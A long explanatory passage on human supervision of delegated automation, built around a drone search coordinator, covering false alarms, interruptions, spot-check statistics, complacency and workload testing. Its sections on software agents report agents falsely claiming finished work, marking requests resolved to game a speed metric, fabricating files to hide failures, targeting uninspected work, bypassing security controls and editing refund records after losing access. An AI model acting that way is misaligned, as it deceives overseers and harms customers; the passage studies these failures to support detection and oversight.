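### Why most alerts can be false

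To apply the rule, the designer needs a realistic value for p, which can be low even with a good detector. Suppose that over several days the drones' software examines 500 unusual events, such as blurred pictures and dips in battery voltage. Only 1 percent are real problems. The software detects 90 percent of those and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the harmless events.

| | Real problems | Harmless events | Total |
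|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Alerts | 4.5 | 24.75 | 29.25 |

The coordinator gets about 29 alerts, of which 15 percent are real. The software classifies 95 percent of events correctly, but harmless events so far outnumber real problems that they still cause most of the alerts.

These alerts are worthwhile if an early report saves 40 minutes. At 3 minutes each, they take her about 88 minutes, and the 4.5 real ones save 180. If an early report saved only 10 minutes, the total saved would be 45 minutes, less than the 88 she spends on the alerts.

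Catching more real problems would barely change the share of alerts that are real. If the software caught every real problem, 17 percent of alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise the share to 48 percent. The drone could also check a suspected problem again before reporting it. If the second check had the same error rates but independent errors, 77 percent of the remaining alerts would be real, although the software would miss about one real problem in five instead of one in ten. A humidity sensor might provide an independent check, but a second picture through the same lens would not.

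False alarms also seem to do harm beyond the time they take. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2004 study of unmanned reconnaissance by Dixon, Wickens and Chang, in which automation that often raised false alarms about system failures was far more disruptive than automation that missed failures. The study recommended against decision aids with a reliability below 70 percent. Whether an alert is worth sending also depends on how common real problems are and how much an early report saves.

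### What interruptions cost

The 3 minutes have to cover more than reading the message. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment by Gopher and colleagues in which people responded more slowly and less accurately when they switched between tasks, and even reconsidering whether to switch hurt their performance. So a message takes some of the coordinator's attention even if she decides to ignore it.

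Timing matters too. Cummings and colleagues give four ways of coordinating interruptions, which McFarlane distinguished in 1999. In the search, they might work like this:

| Method | What happens to the drone's report |
|---|---|
| Immediate | It covers the map until she answers |
| Negotiated | A symbol lights up, and she opens the report when she is ready |
| Mediated | Software holds it until she is off the radio |
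| Scheduled | It arrives with the other reports every ten minutes |

People performed better when they could negotiate when an interruption started. When they had to respond immediately, they dealt with it promptly but could make more mistakes. But with negotiation, people may be badly prepared for an interruption they did not plan. A quiet symbol is also easy to overlook, and unnoticed waits made up most of the waiting time in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. A sensible compromise would be to show the symbol first and cover the map only when the deadline is close.

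Warning people just before an interruption has not helped much. Altmann and Trafton proposed using the gap between an alert and the interruption to help people prepare to resume their work. But cues during this gap did not help people recover faster, and in one study they appeared to slow recovery. Helping people afterwards looks more promising. St. John and colleagues gave people a table of what had changed while they were away, and this appeared to work better than replaying the video. After dealing with drone 3, the coordinator could use a table like this to see at once that drone 1 has finished and drone 2 has four strips left.

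For *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung*, a German dissertation on directing drones at different levels of automation, Rudnick (2024) counted problem reports in realistic work. Four helicopter commanders each flew five simulated missions while directing three drones. The system gave 125 warnings in all, on average 8.8 minutes apart, and Rudnick judged that this did not overburden the commanders. If each warning had taken 3 minutes to handle, the warnings would have filled about a third of their time, so many probably took less.

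The effect depended on the type of warning. The system warned 30 times that a drone was about to cross an airspace boundary, and only five crossings followed. In the other cases the commander cancelled or replanned the task in time, sometimes with the system's help. The system also gave 42 warnings about flying into areas under enemy threat, but drones still entered them 32 times. Rudnick concluded that the agent needed to plan better and the display needed to show the conflict more clearly. He had no missions without warnings for comparison, so it is uncertain how many crossings the warnings prevented.

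The commanders generally rated the warnings helpful. The few low ratings went to warnings that followed an earlier one about the same danger or concerned something the commander was doing on purpose. The coordinator's system could avoid both kinds of warning by updating an open report instead of sending another, and by letting her mark a departure from the plan as deliberate.

### Grouping alarms by task

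One fault can set off many alarms. If drone 3's lens fogs, its software might flag four blurred strips, a damp camera housing, a falling coverage forecast and a late finish. At Three Mile Island, operators received hundreds of alarms and warnings in a very short time. They coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some information that did not fit.

Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid company RTE, describe a similar difficulty in power-grid control rooms. Each application displays its own alarms, and operators have to connect and prioritise them across dozens of screens. The proposed alternative, *hypervision*, organises a single display around tasks. Software combines information from the separate applications and creates a task that contains:

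- the problem, its priority and the time left to solve it
- the context, including related events and the people involved
- the available actions and how well each should work
- the operator's decision, once she has made it.

The software can create a task from a forecast before anything goes wrong. Operators can add tasks, reorder them, set them aside for later, or pass them to a colleague. Marot and colleagues want operators to keep this control partly because automatic prioritisation may be biased.

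For the search, the software could use the task model to find which task depends on the component behind each alarm. It could then merge the alarms that affect the same task and compare the result with the success criterion. The seven alarms from drone 3 would become one report about sector 5, which the coordinator could open to see all seven.

Grouping can also hide information. If drone 3's battery began to fail as well, she might miss the eighth alarm in the existing report, so the software should bring the report back to her attention when a new kind of fault appears. If a radio relay failed, grouping by task would produce three reports, one per drone, for a single cause. The software should instead show the relay once and list the three searches under it. It should also keep a guess such as "probably fogged" separate from the alarms, so she can see whether any of them point to a different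 cause.

Marot and colleagues present a design and suggest testing such assistants on performance, usability, and what operators learn. They report no trial, so the case for hypervision rests on general findings about attention rather than results measured in a control room.

### Repairing one part of a task

Sometimes none of the drone's options is right and the coordinator has to step in. Cancelling the whole search would throw away good work if only one strip is wrong. She can instead move down a level in the task model:

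1. She opens the search of sector 5 and finds the part with the problem, such as the track through the eastern gully.
2. She takes over that part. The drone keeps the rest of its plan and still monitors its battery.
3. She makes the repair, for example by moving two waypoints or aiming the camera herself.
4. The system checks whether the rest of the plan still works and warns her if it does not.
5. She hands the part back, and the drone confirms that it is in control again and sends a new forecast.

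Rudnick describes repairs of this kind in the helicopter simulator. In one mission, a fault left part of a route unphotographed as the helicopter approached. There was no time for a new reconnaissance task, so the commander started the camera's scanning function directly and covered the gap. In another, the commander learned by radio of a restricted area that the system had no record of. The commander moved the affected part of a drone's route and left the rest of the plan almost unchanged.

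Two accidents show why the other steps matter too. In 2016, a drone in Belgium briefly lost its radio link and went into an emergency mode that the operators could not cancel once the link returned. A further software fault sent it about 110 nautical miles in the wrong direction, until it ran out of fuel and crashed in France. The operators had no way to take over even one part of the flight, such as the choice of landing point. In 1999, a Global Hawk drone left the taxiway after reaching 155 knots, a speed somebody had entered by mistake. Checking the human's input might have caught the mistake.

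Handing back control can fail as well. In 1972, an airliner crew over Florida switched on the autopilot to investigate a faulty indicator. Someone then accidentally switched it off by touching the control column, nobody noticed, and the aircraft crashed. People can also keep control for too long. In 33 cases in Rudnick's simulator, a commander was still using a camera that a drone needed for its next task, and released it in time because of a warning.

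Operators also differ in how often they step in. One of Rudnick's commanders did so three to four times as often as the two who did it least. A system that allows repairs may save one operator much more time than another, even on the same missions. About 76 percent of all the commanders' interventions concerned the camera, and the rest concerned the flight path.

### Free or guided access

Rudnick and Schulte found that pilots did better and felt a slightly lower workload with free or guided access to a drone's lower-level functions than with none. Rudnick's dissertation appears to cover the same flights in more detail, and its results are more mixed.

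Five German officers aged 22 or 23, none of them experienced with drones, directed a real drone from a van. Each flew about ten short missions with each level of access, in varying order. The missions included looking into a cave from a particular angle, flying very low, and working around an air-defence site that the system wrongly listed as active. Rudnick evaluated 139 missions, excluding those that strong wind had forced into a simulator. During the flights, the officers also answered questions about the drone's position, a second task meant to show how much attention they had to spare.

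| | No access | Free access | Guided access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer could do | Assign tasks only | Also draw a separate route, and aim the camera at any time | Edit the route of an assigned task, and aim the camera during reconnaissance |
| Time with the target in view from the right angle | 75% of guided | Longest | Second longest |
| Reaching the low flying height | Worst | Best | Slightly behind free |
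| Keeping a minimum distance from the target | Less often than guided | Very rarely | Most often |
| Workload, judged by the second task | Lowest | Highest | Between the two |
| Officers who ranked it first for real missions | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Having no access demanded the least of the officers, but they could not adapt well to situations the automation did not cover. With free access they could get the view they wanted, but they often flew too close and took longer. Guided access avoided these large drawbacks, although drones spent slightly more time within range of enemy weapons than with no access. Rudnick attributed this difference mainly to wind.

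Guided access probably helps because the agent can tell what the change is for. If the coordinator edits the track of an assigned search, the drone can warn her that the detour leaves too little battery for the last strips. If she draws a separate route instead, the drone can't tell whether she still wants those strips searched.

However, the experiment does not isolate this advantage. In the free version, officers could not edit the route of an assigned task, so guided access also had a more convenient editing tool. Rudnick deliberately chose missions that exposed the weaknesses of having no access, and he claims only a trend because only five officers took part. His closing discussion also gives the number of missions as about 60, while the evaluation gives 139.

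Blocking access did not stop people from intervening. Some officers found that pausing a task and resuming it at the right moment made the drone fly in a circle while its camera kept moving along the route. They repeated this to photograph a dangerous stretch without flying the drone into it, but from farther away and with poorer pictures. A simple camera control would have made this workaround unnecessary.

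### Repairing a software agent's plan

Software agents also need people to step in during long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced what it calls an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says it carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But according to Gear Live (2026), people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

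That figure does not show how long the interventions took or whether the agents asked for them. People also could not have watched everything the agents did. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who watched one agent all day would have seen less than a third of the average daily agent work per researcher, so researchers needed either good problem reports or a good sense of when to look.

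*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for repairing such tasks while they run. The Plover agent operates ordinary software through the screen, and the user sees its plan as a list of completed and pending steps. If the agent picks the wrong menu, the user can edit the pending steps, type a correction, or mark the right spot on a screenshot. Plover then proposes a revised plan, shows what has changed, and continues once the user approves it. A repair can change only the pending steps, so finished work stays in place.

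Plover also checks whether the agent is stuck, and stops a step only if the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen stays almost the same. Either sign alone could be harmless, because a page may be slow to load or a second click may be reasonable. Requiring both signs guards against false alarms, as does giving the drone a second check.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested human corrections on 38 tasks that an AI model had failed. In a new run without help, 26 still ended in failure or partial success. With human corrections, 17 of those 26 succeeded completely and 6 partially, after an average of 2.04 interventions per task. Each correction took less than 30 seconds to enter.

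The paper's first author, who knew the system well, made the corrections, so the result is an upper bound on what ordinary users could repair. The minute per task leaves out the time spent watching for mistakes. Some of the improvement may have come from trying again, since 12 of the 38 tasks had succeeded in the new run without help. A fairer comparison would also give the agent another unaided attempt at the remaining 26.

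Only six people other than the researchers used Plover, in an early study that helped shape its design. All six found that marking a screenshot showed the agent where to act more precisely than words did. Several were unsure how their marks would change the plan, and most had trouble judging whether the agent was making progress. Ordinary users might therefore notice problems later than the first author did and take longer to fix them.

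Plover users can also take over the mouse and keyboard, but the plan does not yet record what they do. If the search plan had the same gap and the coordinator flew the drone along strip 9 by hand, the plan would still list that strip as missing, and the drone would fly it again as soon as she handed back control.

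## How tracking by reports fails

Even with good reports and repair tools, the coordinator can lose track of the search. A report can be false or leave out something important. She may stop checking, or no longer be able to take over when she has to. A drone can also send accurate reports about a search that is no longer needed.

### Reports that omit what matters

Drone 2 is flying strips across sector 2 when the wind rises. Its autopilot leans harder into the wind, so the pictures stay sharp but the battery drains faster. The coordinator reads "60% covered, on schedule", which is true but leaves out the wind. A pilot steering by hand would have felt the wind and mentioned it, but the coordinator learns about it only when the battery runs short.

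Tracking by reports can fail because an agent reports only what somebody thought to ask for. The autopilot was coping, so nothing met the software's criteria for a report. The sign of a problem is that two quantities that usually move together no longer do. If a strip normally uses 3 percentage points of battery and now uses 4.5, something has changed, even if coverage is on schedule. The remedy is to report effort as well as results, and to flag effort outside its usual range.

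Software agents also fail to report things they did beyond the task. An agent might accurately report fixing the requested bug but not mention that it changed three other files. One participant in the study *Babysitting AI Agents* had learned to check the full list of changes before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary. The system that stores the code produces that list, so the agent cannot leave anything out.

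### Reports that are false

A Reddit user quoted in the same study found that one of 15 files had not been updated, although the agent had reported that it had. An agent may make this kind of false report because it treats a command it issued as a completed change, or because it has learned to satisfy a measure instead of doing the job. Another user described a team that judged its agent by how quickly it resolved customers' requests. The agent began marking requests as resolved before the customers had confirmed that they were.

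*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones, or fabricating files. The paper adds that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its faults to those parts of the work.

An operator can detect a false report when it conflicts with evidence the agent did not produce, such as an empty file where the report claims a finished chapter. The main countermeasure is to check progress independently, as TaskVM does. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *canaries*, which for an agent are tasks with a known right answer or no possible answer. An operator might ask for a summary of a file she has deleted to see whether the agent reports that it is missing. The coordinator could assign the drone a sector containing a dense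 plantation where no camera can see the ground. If the drone reports that patch as covered, she has reason to doubt its other figures.

### How often users meet such failures

*Babysitting AI Agents* compiled a list of delegation failures from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A researcher read posts from each community until they had found 15 that described a failure, and the team sorted those 120 posts into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for failures the categories did not cover, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23.

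The researchers counted only failures in how an agent handled the work, not cases where it lacked the ability to solve a problem. Using the language model a second time, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The most common category was continuing to run without making progress, at 15 percent, followed by ignoring an explicit instruction, at 13 percent. False accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10 percent.

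People post about what annoys them, so these shares do not measure how often failures happen. The researchers therefore asked each of 73 experienced users about five categories, using a written scenario for each category. The table lists some of the most common failures and the three least common.

| Failure | Participants who had met it |
|---|---|
| Giving in to the user's opinion against the evidence | 15 of 17 |
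| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
| Claiming more certainty than the evidence supports | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 11 of 17 |
| Getting round a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 |

Across all categories, participants had encountered the failure in 187 of 365 cases (51 percent). When asked for an example before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure, and nobody mentioned flattery. Memory alone was a poor guide, so an operator who wants to know how her agent fails should keep a record as she goes or work through a list of possible failures.

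Participants tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Nearly half of the ratings came from people imagining a failure they had never experienced, so the correlation partly reflects what people fear. The counts in the table, by contrast, leave out failures that participants didn't notice, so getting round a security control may be more common than the reported 5 in 17.

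The study recommends changes to agents' interfaces at three points:

- Before the work starts, the agent could show how it has interpreted the task, with a dry run of the whole job if the task is consequential or vague.
- During the work, the interface could group actions under the goals they serve and alert the user when the terms of the task change, instead of asking her to approve each action.
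- Afterwards, it could provide evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay, so that the user need not rely on the agent's account.

The researchers did not test these recommendations. The participants used simpler remedies, most often changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36 percent of the longer-term changes they described. After an agent gave a false account, they tended to check its work by hand.

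### Operators who stop checking

After 30 accurate reports, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. Researchers call the resulting drop in vigilance *complacency*, although at first it may be a sensible response to a good record. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describes it as a tension within delegation. Handing over routine work frees people for harder tasks, but they lose oversight and may come to accept whatever the agent produces.

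Driving research shows the same trade-off. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that with either kind of automation, drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than when driving manually. Highly automated driving let drivers take their attention off the road, whereas drivers using cruise control still had to attend to it. Telling the coordinator to keep watching the drones would defeat the purpose of delegating, which is to free her attention.

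Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. If the coordinator spent 8 minutes on each of her first results and now approves each in one minute, she may have stopped looking, or she may have learned where the faults usually are. Similarly, she may raise fewer objections because she is checking less or because the agent has improved.

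To tell which explanation is right, a colleague could swap ten blurred pictures into one of the week's results and see whether the coordinator notices. If she finds them in a minute, the shorter review is fine. If she misses them, Mitchell and colleagues would have her employer give her a break, a different task or retraining. The colleague must remove the planted pictures before anyone acts on the result.

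Another proposal is for the operator to write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's, which should make her less likely to adopt its answer. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know that their employer times them can also leave a result open for 8 minutes without reading it.

### A spot-check schedule

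Reviewing every result closely would use up much of the time that delegating saves, so Weiss recommends reviewing at least a sample. Suppose a rescue service accepts 25 sector searches a week, and a proper review of one takes 8 minutes. If somebody picks five at random every Friday and checks them against the original pictures, the review takes 40 minutes instead of 200.

After four weeks the service has made 20 checks. If 5 percent of accepted searches are faulty, the chance of having found at least one fault is:

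1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

After 12 weeks and 60 checks, the chance is 95 percent. It depends heavily on how common the faults are:

| Share of searches that are faulty | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

Twenty clean checks don't rule out a substantial fault rate. If 14 percent of searches were faulty, a sample of 20 would still have a 5 percent chance of containing no faulty ones. With 60 clean checks, the fault rate that would have the same chance of going undetected drops to about 5 percent.

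The figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If she notices only half, the chance of finding a fault in 20 checks falls from 64 to 40 percent. The searches to be checked must also be drawn at random after the coordinator has accepted the results, so that neither the drones' software nor the coordinator can treat them differently. The checks cover only the conditions in which the drones flew. Sixty clean checks from a calm autumn are little help in judging searches made in the first snow, or after a software update, when the count should start again.

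Spot checks measure how good the accepted work is, but they leave most of the faults in place. In 12 weeks the service would accept 300 searches, about 15 of them faulty, and its 60 checks would find about three. When a check finds a fault, the reviewer should look for the cause and then go through other searches with the same cause, such as all the flights with the same camera.

Rare, serious faults are a bigger weakness. Suppose the usual fault is a gap that occurs in 5 percent of searches and takes 40 minutes to repair, while one search in 1,000 ends in a false all-clear that wastes 1,200 minutes of the searchers' time. Gaps then take up an average of 2 minutes per search and false all-clears 1.2 minutes, not counting any harm to the walker. Yet 20 checks have only a 2 percent chance of finding a false all-clear. A 95 percent chance would require about 3,000 checks, which would take 400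 hours and cover more searches than the service accepts in two years.

The service can get better evidence by staging the rare event. It could lay a dummy in a red jacket under bracken and see whether the drone's software finds it. The service would learn more about missed people from ten such flights than from years of random checks. It should also review every search of the places where a mistake would matter most, and reserve random checks for faults that nobody has thought of.

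### Operators who can no longer take over

Even a coordinator who notices a fault may be unable to do anything about it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation. Automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails, but people stay skilled and keep track of what is going on by doing the ordinary work. As automation improves, failures become rarer, so the operator has had less practice when one occurs. These failures are also likely to be difficult, since the automation handles the easy cases.

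The coordinator might fly by hand only when a drone's navigation fails in a narrow gully. If she last used the joystick months ago, she has to relearn it there, while flying a drone she has not been following. Engineers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The operator loses skill over months and can also lose situation awareness within minutes.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the main fault is inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. On this view, drone 2 was right to correct for the wind by itself, but wrong to do it silently. If it had kept reporting how hard it was working, the coordinator would have been ready to step in. Slides from NASA make a similar point, that transparency can reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail.

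Norman's argument implies a need for better reports, and Bainbridge's implies a need for regular practice by hand. Both can be right, because a report can restore the coordinator's awareness of the gully but not her skill with the joystick.

#### Evidence from experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the *lumberjack effect*, a prediction that fits Bainbridge's argument. The prediction, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that a higher *degree of automation* (DOA) helps more while the automation works and hurts more when it fails. The degree is higher if the automation does more of the work at a given stage, or covers later stages such as choosing and carrying out actions. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

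| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The figures are rank correlations, which show how consistent an effect is but not how large. A value of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time. The benefit in routine work is clear. The fall in workload was not statistically significant, and two of the 12 experiments found a strong rise. The loss of situation awareness was only just significant.

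The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though it is based on only two of the six experiments. If it holds, highlighting warm shapes on the coordinator's map is fairly safe, but letting the drones decide which gully to search makes it harder for her to take over later. She could keep some of those decisions for herself.

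In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that 14 of the 18 experiments had used students, often on tasks a person can learn in a few hours. In the other four, the correlations with routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average about 0.05. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

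In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the automation guiding crews through a procedure kept working throughout. Crews could answer the questions about which readings were important from general knowledge, without knowing the current values. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. Crews' ratings of how out of the loop they felt did rise with automation. Even so, Wickens and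 colleagues agree that the question remains open for complex work.

Automation that works properly can help an operator deal with a fault in something else, such as a valve. In the same way, the coordinator's map helps her when it correctly shows that a drone is in trouble. But when the drone's own report is wrong, the automation she depends on has failed. The nuclear experiment did not cover that case. The laboratory experiments did, but mostly with people who had no long-practised skill to lose, so they are evidence about losing track of a situation, not about the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

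#### AI agents and the loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, which she needs to do to judge the work. Someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire these habits. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired operators who approve anything fluent will train the next version to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

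The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. It cites developers' own accounts of boredom and lost attention, along with early evidence such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a user can take her time judging a page of search results but has to authorise an agent's actions while a plan is already under way. Another objection, close to Norman's view, is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only a person who still has the skill and energy to question them. The nuclear result is a reason not to assume that experts lose this ability quickly.

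Lost skill stays hidden until an emergency, so an organisation has to look for it in practice sessions, where it shows up as slower takeovers. Once a month, a colleague could interrupt a training search without warning and time how long the coordinator takes to work out where the drone is and give a correct command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Flying a sector like sector 4 by hand once a month would take 37 minutes more of the coordinator's time than delegating it.

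### Tasks whose purpose has lapsed

At 14:10 the missing walker phones her brother from a bus. He tells the police, but the message takes half an hour to reach the coordinator's screen. Until then the drones keep flying, and every report they send is correct. Their success criterion is sharp pictures of the ground, which they can meet whether or not anyone is still missing.

This happens because the operator delegated a task without explaining the reason for it, and the reason changed. *Babysitting AI Agents* illustrates the damage this can do with a scenario the researchers constructed from users' accounts. An agent was paying customers' refunds through a payment service when the company changed its access keys. The agent treated the resulting errors as a glitch and began editing the refund records directly, so it kept recording refunds while customers received no money. Failures to adapt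 to changed circumstances made up 0.5 percent of the failures in the Reddit posts. They may be rare, or users may seldom notice them while the reports look normal.

The figures in a progress report don't show whether a task still has a purpose. A task has probably lost its purpose if nobody can name a decision that its result could still change, so the coordinator should check every open task for this whenever important news arrives. For instance, if a ground team finds the missing walker's rucksack in sector 5, a drone halfway through searching sector 1 may be more useful elsewhere, even though its task is going well.

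She can also build the check into the instruction by giving the purpose and an expiry time: "Search sector 1 for the missing walker. Stop if anyone finds her. Ask me at 15:00 whether to continue." The expiry time also limits how long an agent can run without making progress, a problem 11 of 17 participants had encountered. One of them now sets explicit limits on time and attempts.

An expiry time can also stop useful work. If the radio link fades behind a ridge at 14:58, the drone cannot get an extension, and turning back would leave unsearched half a sector where somebody may be lying. A search drone should probably carry on until its battery limit by default, since an unnecessary flight does little harm. A drone carrying the only blanket and radio should bring them back if it gets no answer, because by then the coordinator may need them somewhere else.

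## Testing whether delegation lowers workload

Before the rescue service buys more drones, it should test whether delegating to them reduces its coordinators' workload. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a demonstration by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that fully automating a task turns it into a monitoring task that somebody has to do, and people are poor at monitoring for long periods. If automation only replaces one kind of load with another, the whole system may perform worse than before.

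### The same search in three conditions

The service could test each coordinator in three conditions:

| Condition | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|
| Manual control | Steers one drone at a time by joystick while the others wait |
| Delegation with reports | Assigns sectors, then reads progress states, problem reports and results |
| Delegation with close supervision | Does the same, but also watches live video from the drones throughout |

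Comparing the first two conditions shows how much delegation lowers her workload. The last two differ only in how much she watches the automation, so comparing them shows how much close supervision adds to her workload.

Each mission could last 40 minutes. The service would measure how much ground the sharp pictures cover and whether the coordinator finds a dummy hidden in one of the sectors. The missions should be equally hard but not identical, because someone who found the dummy in a gully last time would look in the gullies first. The order of the conditions should also vary between coordinators, because practice could improve their results in later missions. In one of Dudek's preliminary studies, ten officers and officer cadets did best when they could choose how to give tasks, but he could not rule out an effect of practice. Three conditions can come in six orders, so with 18 coordinators,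 three can follow each order.

The service could vary the load by sending the coordinator a radio call every four minutes in some missions and every minute in others. Adding drones would also raise the load, but it would change the search itself. With three conditions and two levels of load, each coordinator would complete six missions, or four hours of searching.

The drones should work properly in all six missions. A test in which they fail from the start would miss the complacency that can follow a long run without faults (Onnasch, 2013). The service should therefore add a seventh mission, at high load, with two faults. In one, a drone reports that its battery is failing. In the other, a drone's lens fogs, but the map still marks the ground as covered wherever the drone has flown. A lens can also fog under manual control, so the service can use this fault in all three conditions. A fault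 surprises a coordinator only the first time, so each coordinator should do the seventh mission in one condition only, with six coordinators in each.

People told to watch three videos may not do so. Bahodi et al. (2024) studied how people monitor a group of robots when the system alerts them to misbehaviour. They gave participants points to encourage them to watch every robot and correct problems. The service could do the same, and use an eye tracker to check where the coordinator looks.

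The test also needs success criteria set in advance. Lower workload alone isn't enough, because a coordinator could achieve it by ignoring the drones. Delegation should pass only if workload falls, the drones cover at least as much ground as when flown by hand, and coordinators notice the fogged lens about as soon.

### What the measures miss

No single measure captures workload, and a low workload is of little use if the coordinator no longer knows what is going on. The test therefore needs several measures:

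| Measure | In the search | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | She rates six aspects of the work after each mission | Short peaks, and problems she never noticed |
| Secondary task | She answers radio calls while she searches | Demands that do not compete with the calls |
| Interaction time | Software logs how long she spends on commands and reports | Watching and thinking |
| Situation-awareness probes | The simulation freezes and she answers questions | Anything nobody thought to ask |

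*NASA-TLX* is a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. The person rates each aspect from 0 to 100. The original version weights the ratings by how much each aspect contributed to the workload, but many researchers take a plain average. Here are invented ratings for one coordinator:

| Aspect | Manual control | Delegation with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 65 |
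| Physical demand | 50 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 45 |
| Effort | 65 | 45 |
| Frustration | 45 | 40 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 35 |
| **Average** | **55** | **40** |

Her average workload rating falls by 15 points, mostly because she no longer holds a joystick, but her mental demand rating rises. The separate ratings are therefore a better guide than the average to whether delegation frees her attention. Her performance rating also depends on what she knows. If the lens fogged and she never noticed, she will think the search went well.

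A single rating for a whole mission can also hide a short period of high workload. Suppose her workload is 30 for 40 minutes and then 90 for 5 minutes while she deals with a fault. The average is about 37, well below a steady 50 under manual control, but during those 5 minutes she may be too busy to notice anything else. The service could ask her to rate her workload during the fault separately, once she has dealt with it.

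A *secondary task* measures how much attention the main task leaves over. If a coordinator answers 95 percent of radio calls when she has nothing else to do, 60 percent when she flies by hand and 85 percent when she delegates, delegation has freed some of her attention. But radio calls mainly take up hearing and speech. Dudek's pilots missed more calls when they gave tasks by voice, so a coordinator who assigns sectors by voice could appear busier than one who uses a touchscreen, even if the work is no harder. Using a visual secondary task in some missions would reveal this. She might also neglect the search to answer calls, so the service should tell her the search comes first and check that coverage has not dropped.

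*Interaction time* is objective and easy to log. In the formula for time saved, it covers instructions, repairs and much of the checking. It misses most of the monitoring, because she can watch a drone for ten minutes without touching anything. Eye tracking captures some of that monitoring, although she can look at drone 2 while thinking about drone 3.

Faster interaction isn't always better either. In another of Dudek's preliminary studies, people responded to system messages during a mission. They were faster when they read a message and answered by hand than when they heard it and answered aloud, but they made more mistakes. Dudek recommends measuring mission success instead of the efficiency of each interaction, since mission success is the pilots' goal.

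For *situation-awareness probes*, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screen and asks questions at Endsley's three levels, such as "Which drone has the least battery?", "Why is drone 2 behind?" and "Which sector will finish next?" The probes test memory, but a coordinator doesn't need to remember a battery level she can find on her map in a second. They can also unfairly favour reports if every question is about something in them, because she may score well and still know nothing about the wind. Some questions should therefore cover the weather and the ground teams. Each freeze interrupts the search, so the experimenter can use only a few per mission.

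### The RoboFlag experiments

Early experiments on plays used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple form of Playbook. People supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size. They could direct their robots with plays, waypoints, or both.

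| Experiment | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The delegation interface against an opponent that might attack or defend | More missions succeeded, and they took less time |
| 2 | Free use of both plays and waypoints | Better performance, but slightly higher workload ratings |
| 3 | Eight interfaces, with four or eight robots | Flexible interfaces did better with four robots but not with eight |

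Furukawa, who took part in the third experiment, describes it in more detail in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). The interfaces differed in the type of command, which could be waypoints, plays such as patrolling a border, or "superplays" that committed a group of robots to attack, defence or a mixture. They also differed in whether a command went to one robot, to all of them, or to a group that the player selected. The most flexible interface left both choices to the player.

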